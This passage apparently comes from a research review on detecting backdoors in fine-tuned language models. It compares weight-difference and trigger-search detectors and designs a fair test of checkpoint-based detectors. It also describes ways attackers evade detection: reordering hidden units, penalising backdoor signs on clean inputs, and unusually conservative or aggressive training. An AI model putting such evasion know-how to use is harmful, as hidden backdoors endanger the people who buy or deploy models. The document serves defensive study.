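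Another of their methods looks for the trigger, and ranked it first or second for some of the backdoors. But it ranked the trigger just as high in the controls, so a high rank shows that the model learned to recognize a phrase, not that it has a backdoor. Khilar likewise recovered a trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Someone who finds a candidate trigger can test it by putting it in a prompt and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

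Attackers can also interfere with the comparison. Petrowitsch and colleagues hid backdoors from the weight-based methods by changing the order of a network's hidden units, so subtracting the weights compares unrelated units. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that this reordering would make the weight difference suspiciously large. Comparisons of outputs or activations still worked after the reordering but failed when the training penalised any sign of the backdoor on clean inputs. An attacker who can only poison the data can't use either method, so these attacks matter more to someone buying a model than to a developer who runs the training.

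The best evidence on false positives when classifying a whole model comes from *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026). The backdoor it tested made a model with 270 million weights write code that contacted the wrong web address. A script summarised each weight difference on one page, listing the words the difference affected most and how often the same words appeared for clean fine-tunes. A language model then read the page and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, a false positive rate of 2.2%.

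The same approach found none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. When Bulut gave the language model a comparison of the base and fine-tuned models' outputs on six example tasks, it flagged 41 of the adapters and 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models. A developer who has the base model should therefore compare the two models' behaviour as well as their weights.

### TRACE and PEFTGuard

TRACE scores a model by the harmful share of its weight difference, a/(a + b). If μ_harmful and μ_harmless are the averages from the two kinds of reference run, a and b are the amounts, neither of them negative, that minimise

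‖ΔW − a·μ_harmful − b·μ_harmless‖²

If the best fit is 0.3 of the harmful average and 0.9 of the harmless one, for example, the score is 0.25.

For openly harmful fine-tuning, Bao and colleagues ran a control similar to Petrowitsch and colleagues'. They trained pairs of models on the same prompts, teaching one to answer the harmful requests and the other to refuse them. TRACE distinguished the models that answered from those that refused with an average AUROC of 0.988, so ΔW reflected what the models had learned to do and not just which prompts they had seen.

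The next table compares TRACE with two other methods on the "SolidGoldMagikarp" backdoor, where TRACE did much worse. It gives the AUROC for each base model, pooled across poisoning rates from 1% to 50%. Two rows include the extra reference built from 24 backdoored models.

| Method | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | OLMo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.260 | 0.385 | 0.146 | 0.135 | 0.232 |
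| TRACE with backdoor references | 0.719 | 0.615 | 0.990 | 0.563 | 0.721 |
| PEFTGuard (adapted) | 0.464 | 0.510 | 0.854 | 0.432 | 0.565 |
| Watch the Weights (adapted) | 0.333 | 0.625 | 0.479 | 0.385 | 0.456 |
| Watch the Weights (adapted) with backdoor references | 0.531 | 0.583 | 0.281 | 0.375 | 0.443 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector ranks clean models above backdoored ones more often than not. At poisoning rates of 25% and 50%, the original TRACE had an AUROC of 0.000, so every backdoored model scored below every clean one. Reversing the score would have separated them perfectly. Values such as 0.456, however, are hard to distinguish from guessing in a test this small.

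The reversed ranking may arise because TRACE is responding to some general effect of training on the poisoned examples rather than to the backdoor itself. At a poisoning rate of 50%, the size of the weight difference had an AUROC of only 0.125, so the backdoored models' weights had usually changed less than the clean models' weights. Control models trained on the trigger and the toxic replies, but without learning to connect them, would help settle this.

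The pooled scores also don't fully match the paper's results for each poisoning rate. With the same number of backdoored models at each rate and the same clean models throughout, the pooled AUROC should equal the average across rates. It does for Watch the Weights, but for TRACE the average is 0.135 and the pooled score is 0.232. With backdoor references, TRACE's average is 0.668 and its pooled score is 0.721. For PEFTGuard, the average is 0.432 and the pooled score is 0.565. TRACE with backdoor references ranks first either way, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

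The comparison provides little evidence about the other two methods in their original form. Watch the Weights has no score for whole models, so Bao and colleagues built one by comparing singular vectors with those of the reference runs. They also applied the method to different matrices, because their LoRA adapters did not change the ones Zhong and Raghunathan examine.

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to tell clean adapters from backdoored ones. The network's input is the weight changes an adapter makes, stacked across all layers. For Llama 2 7B, that is more than a billion numbers per adapter. The paper also introduces a collection of 13,300 adapters for training and testing, covering many attacks and base models. On the same SolidGoldMagikarp dataset, at a poisoning rate of 5%, PEFTGuard had an AUROC of 1.000.

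Bao and colleagues' version compressed the weight changes first, and they tested it on other base models and a wider range of poisoning rates. Even at 5% poisoning, its AUROC was only 0.656. Weight differences can still contain strong evidence of a backdoor. With enough labelled adapters, Sun and colleagues separated backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly, so intermediate checkpoints could not have improved detection in that setting.

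### What could intermediate checkpoints add?

Bao and colleagues call each training run a "trajectory", but TRACE uses only its two endpoints. The final weight difference is the sum of the changes between successive checkpoints:

W_T − W_0 = (W_1 − W_0) + (W_2 − W_1) + … + (W_T − W_(T−1))

Someone with only the first and last checkpoints knows the total weight change, but not the change in each interval between them. Knowing the change in each interval would help most if the model learned the backdoor in a short period. Suppose there are 100 intervals, and ordinary learning moves the weights a distance of 1 in each, with every change orthogonal to the others. The total ordinary change is then √100, or 10. A backdoor change of size 2 within one interval would be twice as large as the ordinary change in that interval, but only a fifth as large as the ordinary change over the whole run.

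If the model learns the backdoor evenly over the run, the two endpoints provide clearer evidence than the individual intervals, because each interval contains a backdoor change of only 0.02, a fiftieth of the ordinary change. Checking every interval also creates more chances for a false alarm. With an FPR of 1% per interval and independent errors, a clean run of 100 intervals would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

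Intermediate checkpoints could be especially useful for a model trained from scratch, which has no base model. The developer could subtract the weights at a checkpoint halfway through training from the final weights, which would remove much of what the model had learned by then. This would help only if the model learned the backdoor after that checkpoint. A detector that needs clean models for comparison would also need some trained from the same checkpoint on trusted data.

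Zhong and Raghunathan provide some evidence on whether earlier checkpoints would help. They saved checkpoints every 100 steps up to step 500 in nine full fine-tuning runs, in which the backdoor matured at around step 250. Their detector flagged between 71% and 100% of triggered prompts at step 100, so the weight difference contained signs of the trigger before the backdoor had fully formed. From step 300 onwards, it flagged every triggered prompt in all nine runs. Earlier checkpoints could therefore have given an earlier warning, but they could not have improved detection in the final models.

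Bao and colleagues also saved five checkpoints in each of 60 runs, some of which used openly harmful fine-tuning. In 46 of the runs, the TRACE score tended to rise with the success of jailbreak attacks. Both studies scored each checkpoint separately, so neither measured how much the full sequence adds to the first and last checkpoints. One literature search found no study that did, but it could easily have missed one.

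## How should static and developmental detectors be compared fairly?

A fair comparison tests static and developmental detectors on the same decision, with the same resources and on the same unseen training runs. It then measures how much the training record improves on the best score achieved from the final model alone. A laboratory could do this with fewer than 500 small models, but it would have to avoid several faults common in published evaluations.

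### Common faults

About 73% of the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed tested their defence on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which is much larger and harder. About 5% reported how long the defence took to run. Most did not discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor.

Leaving out clean models can hide a high false-alarm rate. The detector in *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) raised a false alarm on 12 of 48 clean models, or 25%. The paper's other tests could not have revealed this, because they used only backdoored models.

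Single runs are also unreliable. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, the attack success rate after the defence varied a lot for more than half of the defences.

They recommend either using default settings for every defence or spending the same effort on tuning each one. They used the defaults in their own experiments and acknowledge that this probably made several defences look worse than they are. Equal tuning is better here because a developmental detector is new and its developers will inevitably tune it. Le and colleagues' tests of spectral signatures showed how much tuning can matter.

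### One decision and equal resources

The simplest decision to test detectors on is whether a run's training data contained poison. Each run then has one correct label, and each detector gives it one score. A method that scores individual examples needs a fixed rule for turning those scores into one number for the run, such as the size of the largest suspicious cluster.

Some poisoned runs will end without a working backdoor. Their training records may still reveal the poison, which would help the developer find the bad data but would not show that the final model is dangerous. The laboratory can keep these runs in the main test and report a second result for runs whose final ASR is above a level chosen in advance. It should not discard weak backdoors, since TrojAI's tests of models with a low ASR suggest that detectors have the most room to improve on them.

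Both detectors should have the same resources:

- The same clean examples, unlike in Alex and colleagues' tests of BaDLoss.
- The same labelled runs, with the static detector learning from their final models.
- The same amount of tuning, for example 30 combinations of settings for each detector.
- The same computing time. A trigger search can use extra time to start from more random points.

TrojAI shows that a test team can enforce a compute limit. Reese and colleagues ran each submitted detector on a virtual machine with one GPU, ten processor cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. A comparison with developmental detectors should also report how much storage they need, because giving the static detector extra computing time does not offset the space taken up by 20 saved copies of a model.

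Clean and poisoned models should also be about equally accurate on ordinary inputs. Reese and colleagues found that many of TrojAI's false positives were ordinary classification errors, a separate problem from natural trojans. If the poisoned models in an experiment make more mistakes than the clean ones, a detector can score well by recognising poor training.

### Training the runs

In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) tested ways of monitoring language models for damage during fine-tuning. The same design would also suit tests of backdoor detectors. For each random seed, Wang trained a model normally for 300 steps, then continued training from that checkpoint in several ways, one healthy and the others harmful.

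A backdoor experiment could similarly continue each starting checkpoint with clean data and with poisoned data, keeping everything else the same, including the order of the examples. The two runs would then differ only because of the poison and its effects. Some starting points could have a third run that learns a harmless new skill. A possible plan is:

| Set | Clean runs | Poisoned runs | Harmless-skill runs | Purpose |
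|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 50 | 50 | 25 | Build and tune the detectors |
| Calibration | 100 | 0 | 0 | Set the thresholds |
| Test | 100 | 100 | 50 | Compare the detectors once |

This design is limited because an attacker who poisons web text may spread the poison over the whole of training. At least some poisoned runs should therefore contain poison from the first step, and each of these should be compared with a clean run from the same random seed.

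Every checkpoint from a run must go in the same set, as must all the runs from one starting point. Otherwise a detector could recognise a run it had already seen. Treating checkpoints as separate cases also makes an experiment look larger than it is. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested a monitor for fine-tuning that makes a model broadly harmful. They report an AUROC of 0.989 on 468 checkpoints, but these came from only 36 runs, with 13 checkpoints each. If the monitor's errors on two checkpoints from the same run had a correlation of 0.8, the effective number of checkpoints would be

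468 / (1 + 12 × 0.8) ≈ 44

The test set should also contain new triggers. Khilar committed to a written method for scoring tokens before creating eight new triggers that shared no words with the earlier ones. Four of these later influenced the choice of layers to examine, so only the other four tested the complete method. New random seeds are a weaker test but still necessary. Bao and colleagues used different seeds for their reference, validation and test models.

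### Training intensity

Triggers are not the only thing an attacker can change. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested whether detectors still work when the model learns a backdoor more or less intensely than usual. They fine-tuned language models to classify film reviews or hate speech, with a rare word, a sentence or an unusual grammatical structure as the trigger. They trained the backdoored models in three ways:

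| Training | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the ASR reached 70% |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the ASR reached 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 epochs |

The three detectors tested were DBS, PICCOLO and a weight classifier. DBS and PICCOLO search for a trigger. The weight classifier uses summary statistics of each layer and is based on the winning entry in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. It was trained on 80 models and validated on another 20, and all 100 models were trained with settings typical of TrojAI.

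On a set of 140 TrojAI models, the detectors found 69% to 81% of the backdoored models and correctly identified 83% to 100% of the clean ones. But in the main experiment, which used the RoBERTa-Base model, both conservative and aggressive training made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. The next table shows the percentage of backdoored models that each detector found in Yan and colleagues' additional tests.

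| Model and trigger | Detector | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electra-Base, sentence | DBS | 55 | 17 | 48 |
| Electra-Base, sentence | PICCOLO | 100 | 22 | 20 |
| Electra-Base, sentence | Weight classifier | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| RoBERTa-Large, sentence | DBS | 44 | 21 | 47 |
| RoBERTa-Large, sentence | PICCOLO | 62 | 37 | 57 |
| RoBERTa-Large, sentence | Weight classifier | 100 | 89 | 0 |
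| RoBERTa-Base, sentence with correct labels | DBS | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| RoBERTa-Base, sentence with correct labels | PICCOLO | 75 | 60 | 47 |
| RoBERTa-Base, sentence with correct labels | Weight classifier | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, word | Weight classifier | 77 | 17 | 7 |

The attacker gave up little to evade detection. In the main experiment, the average attack success rate (ASR) for each combination of dataset and trigger was 74–91% with conservative training and 75–98% with moderate training. With aggressive training, it was 100% in all but one case. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed within two percentage points of an unpoisoned model's.

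Conservative and aggressive training seem to make trigger searches fail for different reasons. In one case Yan and colleagues examined closely, the true trigger gave a loss of about 5.0 in the conservatively trained model, compared with 0.6 in the moderately trained one. A search might therefore reach the trigger without identifying it as one. In the aggressively trained model, the loss was low at the trigger itself, but the gradient nearby was almost no help in finding it. Aggressive training also changed the weights so much that they no longer resembled those of the models used to train the weight classifier.

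The results for the three training methods cover only backdoored models, so they don't show how the detectors would score clean models trained in the same way. A new threshold could solve the problem if 200 epochs of training lowered the scores of clean and backdoored models equally, but no threshold would if the training made their scores overlap. A comparison therefore needs clean and poisoned runs at every training intensity. If only the poisoned runs lasted 200 epochs, a detector could also achieve a perfect score by recognising long training rather than backdoors.

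A developer who trains the model knows the learning rate and the number of epochs, and can produce clean reference runs with the same settings, but doesn't know the poisoning rate or the trigger. The main test should therefore use familiar learning rates with unfamiliar poisoning rates and triggers. A harder test could also change the learning rate and number of epochs.

### The main test

The main test measures added detection power. Let s be the static score for a run and t the score from its trajectory. The laboratory fits two logistic regressions on the development runs:

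- **Static:** P(poisoned) = σ(a + b·s)
- **Combined:** P(poisoned) = σ(a′ + b′·s + c·t)

Here σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and the fitting procedure chooses the other constants. The laboratory then fixes both formulas, applies them to the test runs, and computes

added detection power = AUROC(combined) − AUROC(static)

The result can be negative if the trajectory score is mostly noise.

The laboratory has to choose the best static detector before looking at the test results. If ten detectors all have a true AUROC of 0.90 and their estimates have independent errors of about 0.03, the highest estimate will average about 0.95 by luck alone. The same applies to choosing a developmental detector. The laboratory should also allow combinations of static detectors as baselines. Otherwise the trajectory score might help only because it adds a second detector, when a second static detector would have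 helped just as much.

A static detector trained on labelled models may classify those models perfectly, and the combined regression would then give the trajectory no weight. To prevent this, the laboratory can divide the development runs into five groups and score each group with a detector trained on the other four. It should do the same for a developmental detector.

A fair comparison also needs a rule for choosing the final checkpoint. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) compares two versions of a detector for computer intrusions, with ten trained copies of each. One version looked much better when the comparison used each copy's checkpoint with the lowest loss on harmless validation data, but the averages were close when it used the last checkpoint. For backdoors, the natural choice is the model the developer would release, which is usually the last checkpoint.

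Besides AUROC, the laboratory should compare how many poisoned runs each detector finds at an FPR of 5%. It can set each detector's threshold at the fifth-highest score among the 100 clean calibration runs. On average, about 5% of new clean runs would exceed that threshold, but with only 100 calibration runs the true rate could easily be between 2% and 10%, so the laboratory should also report the FPR measured on the clean runs in the test set. Setting a threshold for an FPR of 1% would require several hundred calibration runs.

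Because both detectors score the same runs, the informative runs are the ones where they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 16 poisoned runs, with the combined score finding 12 and the static score finding the other four. If the two detectors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time, so the improvement would be suggestive but not convincing.

In the published notebooks, Khilar states in advance what each possible result would mean, including results that would refute the method. Researchers comparing detectors could do the same, for example by stating that an AUROC improvement of less than 0.02 would not justify saving checkpoints.

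### How many runs are enough?

The Hanley–McNeil formula gives an approximate standard error for an AUROC of A, based on n₀ clean and n₁ poisoned runs:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₀n₁)

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). If A is 0.90 and there are 50 runs of each kind, Q₁ is 0.818, Q₂ is 0.853 and A² is 0.81. The formula then gives

SE² = [0.09 + 49 × 0.0082 + 49 × 0.0426] / 2,500 ≈ 0.00103

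so the standard error is about 0.032. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.84 to 0.96, which is too wide to distinguish most good detectors from one another.

Testing both detectors on the same runs helps, because an unusually easy set of runs raises both AUROCs. If r is the correlation between the two estimates, the standard error of their difference is

SE_difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂)

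Suppose adding the trajectory to the static score raises the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.94. If the laboratory tested the two scores on separate sets of runs, the correlation r between the AUROC estimates would be zero and the standard error of the difference would be 0.041, about as large as the improvement. If it used the same runs and r was 0.8, the standard error would be 0.019, about half the improvement. A high correlation is likely on the same runs because the combined score includes the static one.

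Even the paired test may need more than 50 runs of each kind. If the true improvement is 0.04 and the correlation is 0.8, the test would give a statistically significant result only about 54% of the time with 50 runs of each kind, and about 84% of the time with 100, as in the plan above. Reliably detecting an improvement from 0.90 to 0.92 would take roughly 370 of each.

These calculations treat the runs as independent, but runs from the same starting checkpoint are related. In the actual analysis, the laboratory can account for this with a bootstrap that repeatedly draws starting checkpoints at random with replacement, includes all the runs from each, and recomputes the difference in AUROC between the detectors. The spread of the results then reflects both the pairing of the detectors and the dependence between runs from the same checkpoint.

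### Extra looks or information about change?

A developmental detector that examines 20 checkpoints has 20 chances to detect a backdoor, while a detector that examines only the final model has one. As a control, the laboratory can apply the static detector to all 20 checkpoints and use the highest score. This control treats each checkpoint as a finished model and ignores the differences between checkpoints. If a trajectory score adds nothing to this repeated static score, the changes between checkpoints have not improved detection, though saving checkpoints may still be worthwhile.

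A static weight classifier trained only on finished models may fail on half-trained ones. To make the comparison fair on early checkpoints, the laboratory should train a separate classifier for each of the 20 points in training.

Repeated looks also create more opportunities for false alarms. If each look has an FPR of 5% and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean run is

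1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. To keep the overall FPR at 5%, each look would need an FPR of only 0.26%. The monitor that Nghiem and colleagues tested had an FPR of 2.0% per checkpoint, which sounds low. With 13 checkpoints in a run, it would correspond to a 23% chance of a false alarm if the errors were independent.

In practice, neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 checks should be between 5% and 64%. The laboratory can avoid estimating the correlation between scores by taking the highest of the 20 scores from each clean calibration run and setting the threshold from those 100 values. Khilar uses the same approach when looking for a trigger in several parts of a network, taking the highest score over all the parts in each comparison between clean models.

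Another control is to run the static detector 20 times on the final model, each time from a different random starting point. If this works as well as examining 20 checkpoints, the benefit comes from repeating a noisy search.

### Does the order of the checkpoints matter?

If a detector uses how a model changes during training, it should do worse when the checkpoints are in the wrong order. The laboratory can test this by shuffling the order of each run's measurements, retraining the detector on the shuffled development runs and testing it on the shuffled test runs. Without retraining, the detector would probably fail simply because the shuffled inputs differ from those it was trained on.

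Each run needs its own random order. If every run used the same order, the detector could learn, for example, that the fifth number always comes from the first checkpoint, and the shuffling would remove no information.

A detector can also infer the original order of shuffled losses from their values, because losses usually fall during training. Suppose a clean run has losses of 3.0, 2.0 and 1.0 at three checkpoints, and a poisoned run has 3.0, 1.4 and 1.0. Sorting either run's shuffled losses from highest to lowest recovers the sequence. Subtracting the average clean loss at each checkpoint before shuffling prevents this. The poisoned run becomes 0, −0.6 and 0, so after shuffling the detector can still detect that something unusual happened, but not when.

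For measurements of weight change, the laboratory should compute the change between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and then shuffle those changes. Shuffling the checkpoints themselves would produce large jumps between early and late weights, even in clean runs.

If shuffling makes no difference, the detector may still be useful, but a simpler summary, such as the average or the largest value, would probably work just as well.

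### Does the detector only notice novelty?

A sudden change during training may mean only that the model has learned something new. Nghiem and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can cause large changes in a model's internal representations, although a more detailed profile of the changes still separated harmful from harmless runs. A detector trained only on poisoned runs and clean ones without sudden changes could learn to flag any new skill.

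The harmless-skill runs test for this. They should match the poisoned runs in the number of altered examples, when those examples appear and how much the model's loss on them falls. Three kinds of harmless run would be informative:

| What the model learns | What an alarm would suggest |
|---|---|
| A general skill, such as a new type of arithmetic | The detector responds to any sudden learning |
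| A repeated phrase that leaves the answer unchanged | The detector responds to unusual text |
| A phrase that makes the model answer in Spanish | The detector responds to behaviour that depends on a phrase |

Khilar built the second kind into the backdoored models' training data. Alongside the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the training prompts included phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", which appeared equally often but came with honest answers. The method therefore could not succeed just by finding a phrase that was familiar from training.

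The third kind is the hardest, because the model may learn a harmless response to a phrase the same way it would learn a backdoor. The only difference may be whether the developer wanted the behaviour. A detector that flags these runs but not the other two kinds would still be useful, since it would give the developer a short list of hidden conditions to check. The laboratory should report the results for each kind separately, using the threshold from the ordinary clean runs. The harmless skills in the test should also differ from those in the development runs, so that the detector can't pass by memorising exceptions.

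### Scoring early warning separately

A detector that needs the final model can't give a warning before training ends. If a developmental detector raises a correct alarm a fifth of the way through a run, the developer can save up to 80% of the computation and look for the poison sooner. This is an advantage even if both detectors are equally accurate at the end, but it should be scored separately from detection power.

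For each poisoned run, the laboratory records when the first poisoned example appears in training, when the backdoor begins to work (its onset) and when the detector raises an alarm. It could define onset as the first of two consecutive checkpoints with an attack success rate (ASR) above 50%, measured with the known trigger. Suppose the first poisoned example appears at step 1,000 and onset is at step 3,000. An alarm at step 2,400 gives a lead time of 600 steps, but an alarm at step 800 is a false alarm because training has not yet included any poisoned examples.

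The detectors must have the same false positive rate over a complete clean run, because a detector that always raised an alarm at the first step would have long lead times. The main result should be the share of all poisoned runs in which the alarm came after poisoning began and no later than the backdoor's onset. The average lead time alone would be misleading because it leaves out the runs that a detector missed.

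Nghiem and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm at or before the start of the harmful behaviour in 20 of 24 runs (83%). With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 63% to 95%.

Early warnings should also be compared with a simple baseline. Wang's monitor tracked how spread out a model's internal representations were, and it detected all three kinds of damage within 60 steps. But it warned earlier than the ordinary loss on held-out text in only one of nine tests, and by only ten steps. It also raised false alarms on healthy runs that weren't used to set its thresholds.

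A static detector applied to each checkpoint during training, with its threshold adjusted for repeated testing, is a better baseline for backdoors than held-out loss. Held-out loss would be a weak baseline because clean text does not contain the trigger. A developmental detector would have to warn of more backdoors before their onset than the static baseline, at the same false positive rate per run.
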